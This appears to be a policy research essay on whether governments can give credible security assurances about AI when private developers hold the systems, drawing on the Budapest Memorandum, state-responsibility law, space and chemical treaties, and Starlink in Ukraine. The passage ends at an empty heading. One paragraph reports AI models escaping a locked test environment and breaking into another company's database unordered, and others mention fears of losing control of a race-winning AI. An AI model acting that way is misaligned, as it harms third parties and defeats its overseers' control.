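# Private AI developers and the security assurances that governments give

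## What a security assurance is, and why it matters who holds the AI

A security assurance is a promise by one state about how it will treat the security of another. Governments have given such promises mainly to countries that agreed to do without nuclear weapons. Researchers have begun to ask whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence (AI). The leading country would promise not to use its lead against countries that stay out of the race to build the most capable systems. The nuclear record is only a partial guide, because governments owned the nuclear weapons they promised not to use, whereas companies own the leading AI systems.

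A state gives a negative assurance when it promises not to attack, coerce or threaten, and a positive assurance when it promises to help, defend or supply. In the case of AI, a positive assurance could mean access to the leader's systems. A state can keep a negative assurance by doing nothing, but it tends to have to act on a positive one at a bad time, when doing so means spending money or losing lives.

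### The Budapest Memorandum

The best-known example contains both kinds. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, after those of the United States and Russia, as Belenkina and Zsámboki recount in *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, President Leonid Kuchma handed over Ukraine's accession to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most of the world's states have renounced such weapons. Ukraine also committed to removing all nuclear weapons from its territory within a set period. In return, Boris Yeltsin of Russia, John Major of the United Kingdom and Bill Clinton of the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), usually known as the Budapest Memorandum. Belarus and Kazakhstan received nearly identical documents.

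The text has six short articles, and four of them are negative assurances. The three powers undertook to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders (article 1). They would not threaten or use force against Ukraine, and would never use any of their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter (article 2). They would not use economic coercion to make Ukraine's sovereign decisions serve their own interests (article 3). They also repeated for Ukraine an existing pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty, unless such a member attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear power (article 5).

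The positive part is much weaker and includes no promise to defend Ukraine. Under article 4, the three powers would seek immediate UN Security Council action to assist Ukraine, but only in the event of aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". Article 6 adds that the parties will consult if a question arises about the commitments.

Russia seized and annexed Crimea in early 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. Both acts seem clearly to breach the memorandum's first two articles. The United States and the United Kingdom kept their own promises not to attack Ukraine. Article 4 gave Ukraine little help, since Russia fought with conventional weapons and in any case holds a veto in the Security Council. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, which put the promise on the international record but gave Ukraine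 no new way to enforce it.

This is a discouraging precedent for a country weighing a similar exchange over AI, but a fairly specific one. There was no question that the Russian government controlled its army, and the promise failed because that government, one of those that gave it, decided to break it.

### The proposed bargain over AI

In a rough sketch of the AI version, one country, the forgoing state, gives up frontier development, meaning training systems at least as capable as the best that exist. In return, the government with legal authority over the leading developers, the home government, promises not to use their AI to attack, coerce or threaten the forgoing state. Most writers treat the United States as the home government. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier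 by seven months on average since 2023.

A state that leads in AI may offer such an assurance because the alternatives would leave it worse off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that could enforce agreed rules on AI chips, contrasts two kinds of guarantee. The leader could preserve the balance of power by holding back its own development or sharing the technology, but this would give up most of its advantage. Or it could keep developing AI and give a narrower guarantee of sovereignty, such as a promise to respect other states' sovereignty or not to undermine their nuclear deterrents. The study concludes that leading states would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, provided they can make it credible.

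The forgoing state also needs a reason to sign. One material incentive is the sharing of AI resources and technologies, which could draw in states that are not at the forefront, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. Such sharing would be a positive assurance, added to the negative one.

Much of the thinking about how a leader could make its promise believable comes from Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which addresses a slightly different problem. They want to stop a frightened rival from attacking the United States before the country acquires powerful AI, and they do not ask the rival to give up its own programme. They point out that a rival still building AI may expect to catch up, and so need American restraint to last only until then. A state that gives up its programme has to trust the promise more, because it cannot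 expect to catch up. It needs the assurance to last as long as the lead does, and giving up the programme may itself prolong that lead.

### Whether AI could confer a decisive advantage

How much a state risks by holding back depends on what a lead in AI makes possible. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely.

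*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats it as a real possibility that AI could upend the nuclear balance. AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that leaves a rival unable to strike back. Either would give one state what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" on power. The paper also describes a lesser outcome, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact.

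In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives serious reasons to doubt the extreme case, in which AI cancels nuclear deterrence. He argues that AI would have to give its owner either a first strike that completely disarms a nuclear rival or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike means finding and destroying submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at more or less the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the probability of success. The defender could also use decoys to make the task harder. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state that feared it from smuggling small nuclear devices into the adversary's cities in advance.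 Fearon cites North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion even though it has a minuscule economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States.

Others reach similar conclusions. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that American nuclear weapons can't be hacked directly because they are not networked, though an attacker might reach the systems that transmit launch orders. It also argues that physics limits how much usable sound from a submarine carries through churning water. Patell and Guest base their whole proposal on the fear of a decisive advantage, but say it is "not at all clear" that one is possible.

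The doubt is well founded but limited. Fearon himself concedes that his argument would fail if one side were first to get an AI capable of something like targeted mind control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are sceptical that anyone can settle the matter in advance, since the system would by definition be far cleverer than the people discussing it. They also note that fear of a first strike can make states quicker to use force even when the fear is unjustified.

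The other limit matters more for security assurances. Fearon's argument covers only states that have nuclear weapons, and perhaps those protected by an ally's. Most countries that might forgo frontier AI have no such weapons, and either lack a nuclear-armed ally or are unsure of the one they have. A state leading in AI could threaten them without defeating anybody's deterrent. Cyberattacks, influence operations or economic pressure might be enough, and these fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. So even if nobody can ever obtain such an advantage, a state that forgoes frontier AI still faces threats that the home government's assurances could address.

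### Why a promise may not hold

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe the promisor will keep. Game theorists apply a stricter test, which Patell and Guest also report: keeping the promise must be the rational choice at the moment when the promisor could break it.

If the home government is held back only by what it would lose in reputation, trade and allies by breaking its promise, the promise is credible only while those losses would be greater than the gains. But both can change over time, and the forgoing state has to judge them in advance.

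What deters a government today may not deter it once it has become far stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. The gain from a breach (*G*) rises because a stronger state can take more and fears retaliation less. The cost (*C*) falls because a state with a large enough lead may not need other states again, so concern for its reputation may no longer restrain it. Sums of money that look huge now could also look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. A government with aggressive intentions therefore has every reason to give the assurance and behave well until *C* no longer exceeds *G*, and during that time outsiders can't distinguish it from a government that means to keep its promise.

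The second difficulty, the type-shift problem, is that a government's aims can change. The usual models of signalling between states assume that each state's "type", meaning its underlying aims, stays the same. In practice, new officials take over, and the old ones may start to want different things as they become able to achieve more. Even a sincere assurance may therefore lapse when the people who gave it leave office or change their aims. The Budapest Memorandum illustrates this but does not prove it. Yeltsin signed for Russia, and Vladimir Putin was president in 2014 and 2022.

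Neither problem makes assurances worthless. Patell and Guest stress that a real rival would not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether the United States would want to use it. A promise that shifts the rival's estimates a little may be enough to prevent a war. It is less clear whether such a promise could persuade a state to give up frontier AI, because a state needs more confidence to disarm than to refrain from attacking.

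### Companies hold the systems

Article 2 of the Budapest Memorandum refers to "their weapons". In 1994 it was clear whose weapons these were, because the three governments owned their warheads, stored them and commanded the people who could launch them. A matching clause on AI would be much harder to write.

A developer is a company that trains and runs the most capable AI systems. It holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that it had trained a model called Mythos and would not make it generally available, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, discusses the episode in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Anthropic claimed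 that Mythos could disable software that power plants, banks and armed forces depend on. Some people doubted this, but the head of the US central bank and the Treasury secretary took it seriously enough to call bank leaders to an urgent meeting. Anthropic had built a system with obvious military uses, and it was Anthropic that decided to hold it back.

The US government, meanwhile, is a customer, and has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses of AI. Developers know that the technology they are selling has strategic importance. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations.

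So the bargain has three parties, although only two would sign it. The home government gives the assurance, and the forgoing state gives up its own programme in exchange. The developer holds the AI that the assurance covers, but has promised nothing. The developer's role also makes the type-shift problem worse, since a company's executives, owners or intentions can change without any change of government.

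The promise can fail in more ways when three parties are involved. The home government may decide to break it, as Russia did, and may do so with systems it has bought or taken over from a developer. Or the developer may act against the government's will, for example by running an operation against the forgoing state for a paying client, or by cutting off access that the government had promised.

An AI system could also do the harm without either of them deciding on it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a locked test environment and broken into another company's production database, as AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* reports. Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, so the episode is a poor guide to how often systems in ordinary use would do this. Rendall and colleagues fear a far worse case, in which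 the state that wins the race loses control of the AI it has built. Its assurances would then be worthless, even if they were sincere.

Nuclear arsenals carried comparable risks from disobedient officers and false alarms. But the government that gave the assurance also ran the chain of command and could tighten it. With AI, a private company does much of the work of reducing these risks.

Writers who take the problem seriously have drawn three different conclusions. Some argue that a home government can give assurances on its companies' behalf, since it makes the laws they operate under and its own agencies would carry out any serious attack. Others argue that a government cannot make promises about what a company holds, so an assurance from the government alone leaves part of the danger uncovered. A third group argues that developers should give assurances themselves, alongside the government's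 or in place of them.

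## The view that a government can answer for its companies

On this view, a government that promises not to use AI against another state is promising how its own soldiers and spies will act, so it matters fairly little that a company trained the AI. Most of the measures Patell and Guest propose apply to the US government, so early in their paper they address the objection that companies hold the capability. They answer that actions serious enough to threaten another country's survival would presumably be carried out by parts of the government, such as the military. They also give three reasons to think that the gap between government and companies matters less than it seems to.

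### Three replies to the objection

One reason is that the government can buy the capability while the companies stay independent, and the military awards to four American developers show that it wants to. Patell and Guest add that private contractors make many American military systems. Private companies build American bombers, yet nobody thinks this prevents the United States from promising not to bomb a country.

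This argument is hard to fault when applied to the government's own use of AI, but it doesn't cover everything else a developer might do. An aircraft maker hands over the aircraft and has no air force of its own. A developer that sells the Pentagon access to a model normally keeps the weights and can still run the same model for other customers or for itself.

The government may also become more closely intertwined with the companies, as several writers whom Patell and Guest cite expect. The party making the promise and the party holding the AI might then be nearly the same. But the state forgoing its programme would have to give it up before finding out whether this forecast was right. It might not welcome closer ties either, because they would put more of the capability in the hands of the one party that also commands an army, which would make the power-shift problem worse.

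The last reply is that adversaries may think the links between government and companies are close even if they are in fact limited. Patell and Guest's example is AlphaGo, which reached superhuman performance at the board game Go. Its maker, DeepMind, was a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Chinese military researchers nonetheless consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a 2025 study by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote.

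This explains why rivals fear the state, and that may be enough for Patell and Guest's purpose, because if a rival fears the US government, the US government is the right party to reassure it. But the rival's fear does not show that the state controls the company. A state about to give up frontier AI needs to know whether the control is real, and an assurance based on a mistaken belief would lose its value as soon as somebody checked. The belief still supports the view in one way, because a government that expects to be blamed for what its companies do abroad has its own reason to restrain them.

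If the worst threats would come from the state, the state can do a good deal by itself to make its promise believable. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They would tighten the rules on covert action, which in extraordinary circumstances let a president inform only eight congressional leaders. For weapons derived from AI, they would also end the waivers that keep details of some secret programmes from all but a few members of the oversight committees. These rules would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or seem likely to last, more than a week, whereas an attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no troops and last only an afternoon.

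No developer has to agree to any of this. But some of the more ambitious ideas again depend on the companies. One is to house many AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over and that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Companies own much of this hardware, so the government would need power over those companies before it could offer the chips as security, and whether it has that power is the point in dispute.

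### When a company's act counts as the state's

The second half of the case is legal. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution in its articles on state responsibility, and the UN General Assembly took note of them that December. The articles are not a treaty, but according to the textbook chapter *State responsibility*, they are generally accepted as a reliable restatement of customary international law. They are therefore a good guide to what a home government already has to answer for.

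International law does not attribute the conduct of people and corporations to a state merely because they have its nationality. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that this would be possible in theory, but that the law avoids it, partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. An American developer's conduct is therefore attributable to the United States only if something besides nationality connects the two.

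An act is most clearly attributable to a state when one of the state's organs committed it. Article 4 covers ministries, courts, police and armed forces, at every level of government. If a military cyber unit used a commercial model to shut down the forgoing state's power grid, the attack would be an act of the home government, whoever had trained the model. This would be true even if the unit had exceeded its orders, because article 7 attributes unauthorised acts to the state when an organ commits them in its official capacity. In the kind of case that Patell and Guest have in mind, then, the law already holds the government responsible, as this view requires.

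Article 5 covers bodies outside the government, occasionally including private companies, that national law has given some governmental authority. The commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as conduct of the state but whose ticket sales do not. The law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and the commission calls this a narrow category. It might include offensive cyber operations that a developer had a legal mandate to run, but almost certainly not training a model or selling chatbot subscriptions.

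A company may also act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, which article 8 covers. The International Court of Justice has set a demanding test for control. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses. In a passage that the IHRDA case-law database reproduces, it reasoned that even general control over a highly dependent force was not enough. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. This weakens the argument from procurement, at least as a legal argument. If arming a rebel force did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, buying software from a developer is unlikely to make it responsible for the developer's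 conduct.

Finally, under article 11, a state is responsible for conduct that it adopts as its own after the event. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the court treated it as Iran's act from then on. A home government that took credit for a company's unauthorised attack, and kept up the pressure that the attack had created, could likewise be held responsible for it.

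This leaves a gap when a developer acts for itself or for a private client and the government neither orders the act nor approves of it. States can close that gap by agreement, because the commission's limits on attribution apply only in the absence of "a specific undertaking or guarantee". In the assurance, the home government could agree to answer for every frontier developer in its jurisdiction. The forgoing state would then no longer have to show who ordered the act.

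The home government also could not later plead that its own law gave it no power over the company, because a state can't use its national law as an excuse for breaking an international obligation. In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission applied this rule to federations, holding that a federal state answers for its constituent states even where its constitution denies it any control over them. The ruling would not extend to companies without a special clause, but a government that had expressly promised to answer for its developers would find it hard to escape the same reasoning.

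### The duty to take reasonable care

Even without a special clause, a government can be responsible under the duty of due diligence for its own failure to prevent what private parties do. The best-known source of this duty is the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with heavy loss of life. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had failed to warn approaching ships. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

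After gunmen murdered members of an international border commission on Greek soil in 1923, a panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue and arrest the criminals. The International Law Commission makes the same distinction with the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host government is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or to regain control of it.

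This is useful to a forgoing state because it covers the developer that acts alone. The US government would also struggle to claim that it did not know what the systems could do, since Mythos alarmed its own officials. A government that knew this and made no attempt to secure or supervise such systems would have a weak defence if somebody used one to attack another country.

The weakness of due diligence is that it requires only reasonable effort. If the home government took every reasonable precaution and a developer's system still disabled the forgoing state's hospitals, the home government might not be in breach. What counts as reasonable is also far from settled for a technology this new. A forgoing state would want the assurance to specify the precautions, and two existing treaties offer possible models.

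### Treaties that reach private activity

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the closest precedent for this view. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for private companies. According to the text published by the FAA, the American regulator of aviation and commercial launches, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out, and must assure that those activities conform to the treaty. The UN's space office, UNOOSA, lists this responsibility among the treaty's basic principles, along with a separate rule that makes states liable for damage caused by their space objects.

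Article VI treats a company's activity in space as a national activity, so the government answers for it whether or not it had effective control of the company's satellite. The article also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of non-governmental activities by the appropriate state. Moriba Jah, who studies the tracking of objects in orbit, takes this to mean that no entity will operate in space without authorisation. A government that lets a company launch without permission has therefore failed in its duty, even if the satellite never harms anyone.

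An assurance on AI could borrow Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty almost word for word. The home government would accept responsibility for frontier AI activities in its jurisdiction, whether by public bodies or companies, and would undertake to authorise and continuously supervise what the companies do. The article's history is also encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it despite their rivalry. The Soviet Union distrusted private actors but settled for having their governments answer for them.

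The comparison is imperfect. A rocket launch is conspicuous and fairly rare, and in 1967 there was hardly any private space industry to supervise. An AI developer may serve millions of users from buildings that look the same from outside whatever the computers are doing. Authorising a training run would be a bit like authorising a launch, but continuously supervising how people use the resulting model would be a much bigger job. Jah's interest in article VI comes from the rapid growth in the number of objects in orbit.

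The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how governments can extend a treaty's obligations to private companies that do not sign it. Each member state undertakes never to develop, produce or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires it to pass criminal laws that prohibit the same activities by anyone on its territory and by its nationals abroad. The United States passed its implementing law in 1998. Firms that handle listed chemicals report to their government, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation's inspectors can visit private plants.

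The state thus promises other states that it will not do something, then extends that promise to firms by making the same conduct a crime at home. A home government could do this with AI by making it an offence for a developer to attack the forgoing state or knowingly help a client to do so. It could also require developers to report on their most capable systems. It would not need developers' consent, just as governments did not need the consent of chemical manufacturers.

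How well the method works depends on national law and on what inspectors can see. The American statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and a government could easily want a similar exception for AI. Inspectors can sample and test a chemical, but hacking tools are harder to classify because a developer might use the same model to find weaknesses in a client's network and to break into someone else's.

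### Proposals for AI on the same plan

The idea of holding states accountable for the AI companies in their territory goes back at least to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or individual projects. To be certified, a state would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. The paper's closest model is civil aviation, in which an international body audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and other states can refuse aircraft from a country that falls short.

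In one version, a certified state would license the development and release of frontier models, the firms that train them, and the operators of large data centres. The rules might apply, for example, to models that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetical operations to train and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A company would have to tell its regulator about the training procedure, data and hardware before creating a model. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms.

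National regulators would do most of the monitoring, which would make it harder for foreign inspectors to learn trade secrets. States without the expertise could ask the international body to monitor firms for them. Participating states would enforce the system by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

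A forgoing state would find two problems with this proposal. First, it covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as the military or intelligence, which are probably the systems the forgoing state has most reason to fear. Certification could therefore supplement the home government's negative assurance but not replace it. The two would fit together fairly well, since certification deals with companies and the assurance with the government's own conduct. Second, losing access to markets is a weaker threat against the country that leads in AI. Its customers may need its systems more than it needs their trade, and Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the scheme.

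*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would halt progress towards AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Under article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" such development within its borders and jurisdiction. Under article IV, it may neither conduct large training runs itself nor permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Under this wording, a government could not excuse a breach by saying that a company was responsible.

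The limit is again 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which Trager and colleagues had given as an example of where licensing might start. Here, training above the limit would be illegal, and some existing models already exceed it. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a party would have to report a run before it began and give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

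This is a different bargain from an exchange of assurances, because the leading states would stop as well. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not exist. The draft still shows how detailed a government's promise about its companies could become. It concentrates on training and mostly avoids controls on use, on the reasoning that dangerous systems should never be created. Once a system that could cause a catastrophe exists, the rules have to cover its use too, and Scher and colleagues expect such controls to be more invasive. In an exchange of assurances, the home government's companies would keep their frontier systems, so the use of those systems would have to be supervised.

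### Responsibility before the harm

Legal responsibility can look like a poor substitute for safety. When a state breaks its obligations, the injured state can demand that it stop and make reparation. That right is worth little to a country that has already lost decisively, because nobody may have the power to make the winner comply. Even in much less extreme cases, a ruling can come too late. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, while his case was pending. The court noted that the governor of Arizona was responsible for carrying out the order and had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand that same day. Two years later the court found that the United States had breached its obligations.

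The reply is that a duty to authorise and supervise applies before anyone comes to harm. Under a clause like article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the home government would breach its promise as soon as it let a developer train or run a frontier system without authorisation and supervision. The state that had given up its own programme could then object, or treat the failure as grounds for restarting that programme while it still had some chance of catching up. It would have no such warning under a promise that only forbade attacks.

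This is a good reply, and probably the best reason to prefer a detailed assurance to a general one. It depends on whether the home government can make developers comply, and on whether anyone would notice a lapse soon enough. The warning also becomes less useful the longer the forgoing state has been out of AI development, since its engineers will have left and its chips will be out of date. An assurance could allow for this by letting the forgoing state keep enough people and equipment to resume, though that would make its renunciation less convincing.

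Supervision has another limit, even under better law. A licensing system can stop a company from acting without the government's permission, but the government can still give permission. If the home government decided to use its developers' systems against the forgoing state, the powers it had acquired to keep its promise would make it easier to break that promise.

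## The view that a government cannot promise what a company holds

On the second view, the home government's control over its developers is too uncertain for it to promise what they will do with systems they own. A government can accept legal responsibility for a company without being able to control it, but a forgoing state cares mainly about control.

### Relying on an agent

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on someone else, the agent, to act on its behalf, and runs into trouble when the agent has its own aims, knows more than the principal and can act before the principal steps in. A family that hires a builder has a mild version of the problem.

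When a government gives an assurance about AI, it is the principal and the developers in its country are the agents. Each developer has investors, customers and rivals to consider, and its executives may hold strong opinions on foreign policy. Its engineers know more than most officials about what its models can do. Because it holds the weights and has the computers to run them, it can act without asking anybody.

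In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. These decisions affect what a government's assurance is worth, because they determine how dangerous the systems are and who can use them. Chesterman also points to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, governments commit to making their own digital laws comply with international law, but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

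A government can try to deter a developer from breaking the assurance by threatening to punish it. Suppose the developer would gain *B* from an act that breaks the assurance, the government would discover and punish the act with probability *p*, and the developer would lose *F* if punished. If the developer weighs only these amounts, the threat deters it when *pF* is greater than *B*. What the government would lose by breaking its own promise (*C*) must also exceed what it would gain (*G*). The forgoing state therefore depends on two conditions, and it can measure neither from outside.

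The developer's better information reduces *p*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) warns that without mandatory reporting and similar measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *F* is smaller if the government depends on the company, because punishing the company would also hurt the government. *B* may grow as the systems become more capable.

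A government may not even want much control over its AI developers. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) draws on theories of international political economy to argue that states often have an incentive to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them. One of the paper's examples is the United States, which preferred to privatise the internet and exploit it for national power rather than regulate it with other states. A government that benefits from its developers' strength could easily be lenient with them, whatever it has promised other governments.

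### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is probably the clearest example of a company controlling something an army needs. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, SpaceX supplied Ukraine with free terminals, and Ukrainian forces came to rely on them to communicate, operate drones and aim artillery.

In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk for Starlink coverage so that it could attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Musk refused because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. He had no military contract at the time, as Copp (2023) reported for the Associated Press, so he broke no agreement with Washington.

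The first published account, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, wrongly claimed that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had deactivated nothing, because it had never activated the service there. Isaacson then conceded that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage as far as Crimea, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. The Washington Post, which had run an extract, said in a correction reproduced by Mediaite that Musk had disabled coverage near the coast before the attack began and then refused to activate it. The corrections leave it unclear whether the service had ever worked there, but according to both, Ukraine asked for it and Musk refused.

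Musk later gave another reason, at a conference in September 2023. He said that American sanctions covered Crimea, so SpaceX needed explicit government approval to provide a connection there. He would have turned it on if he had received a presidential directive, he said, according to the Kyiv Independent. If so, the US government could have changed the outcome by giving permission or an order. The Crimea refusal is therefore weaker evidence of private control than people often take it to be.

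A Reuters investigation, which The Asian Age ran as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), found that Musk ordered staff to cut coverage around Kherson in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Three people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to hit targets, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though they later retook the town. Panicked Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon and got few explanations. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. Reuters couldn't establish whether American officials had spoken to Musk about the outage.

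The US government responded mostly by buying Starlink service. By mid-2023 the Pentagon had a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine. That September, Defense Mirror reported, citing Isaacson, that Musk had given the Pentagon control of part of the service. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, told reporters that the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in wartime. Without them, he said, the military might find such systems convenient in peacetime but could not rely on them in war. By the end of 2024, American contracts gave 3,000 terminals in Ukraine access to Starshield, a more secure military version of Starlink, according to Bloomberg Government.

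This did not settle who was in charge. In mid-October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour, which made Russian drones much harder to intercept. Musk said the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits. President Trump said he did not know who was responsible. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the Pentagon had not "pulled anything back" and that Starlink set its own terms of service. El Cronista's *Elon Musk holds a switch over the war in Ukraine* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which American officials said Musk had ordered the cap. Some of them said he had acted alone, while another source said he had first spoken to Trump. The Hungarian news site 444 (2026) reported that two American officials and a European one had told Reuters the order came from the White House.

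Four years after Crimea, with contracts and a dedicated military service in place, outsiders still could not tell whether the government or the company had made the decision. A forgoing state could have the same problem with AI. A special clause might make the home government answerable whichever of them decided, but the forgoing state would not know whom to press to undo the damage.

The government has also struggled to threaten SpaceX with the loss of government business. After Musk and Trump fell out in 2025, White House officials concluded that they couldn't cancel the company's military contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. According to a report carried by Military Times (2026), SpaceX argued during the 2026 war with Iran that the Pentagon should pay about $25,000 rather than $5,000 for each Starlink connection on its attack drones. The Pentagon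 reportedly agreed, and no other company offered a comparable service. Musk and a Pentagon spokesman disputed the report. If the report is right, *F* can be small even when the principal is the most powerful government in the world.

The SpaceX case applies most directly to positive assurances about AI, because SpaceX did harm by withholding a service. If the home government promised a forgoing state access to AI systems, a developer could prevent it from keeping that promise by refusing to provide the access. The case is weaker evidence about negative assurances, because SpaceX attacked nobody, and a company takes a much bigger legal risk by attacking a foreign country than by refusing a customer.

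The United States had no real substitute for Starlink, but several American companies sell very capable AI models, so the government could replace a disobedient supplier more easily. But having several developers makes a negative assurance harder to keep, because it has to hold for all of them. One of them, xAI, is now a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK.

AI is also harder to take away from a company than a satellite network, because weights are easy to copy and a government could not be sure it had seized every copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but only a few are needed to run it. A developer ordered to delete a dangerous model could secretly keep a copy. Barnett considers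 verifying the deletion of weights an unsolved problem, so even if the developer obeyed, the home government would have no reliable way to prove this to the forgoing state.

### Influence over the supervisor

A developer may also change what its government wants. Barnett examines whether governments will keep the ability to restrain AI development, and he thinks company influence is one way they could lose it. AI companies will probably become richer and more powerful, and their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain a great deal from building it. Barnett expects the companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and perhaps to use their own AI systems to sway the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that tried to discredit the company's critics.

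An assurance could weaken in this way without anyone openly breaking it. The home government might cut its inspectors' budget or exempt certain models from licensing without changing the text of the promise. The forgoing state could complain about each change, but it would have no vote in the home country and far less money to spend on lobbying there.

However, Barnett classifies company influence as reversible, whereas he thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Voters can turn against an industry, and a later government can restore the rules. But he also expects company influence to deepen society's dependence on AI, which he considers difficult to reverse. A state that has given up its own programme may also be unable to wait for opinion in the developer's home country to change. Still, lobbying for lighter regulation is different from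 lobbying for an attack, so this argument shows how supervision might fail, but not why a developer would want to harm such a state.

### Seizure of power by insiders

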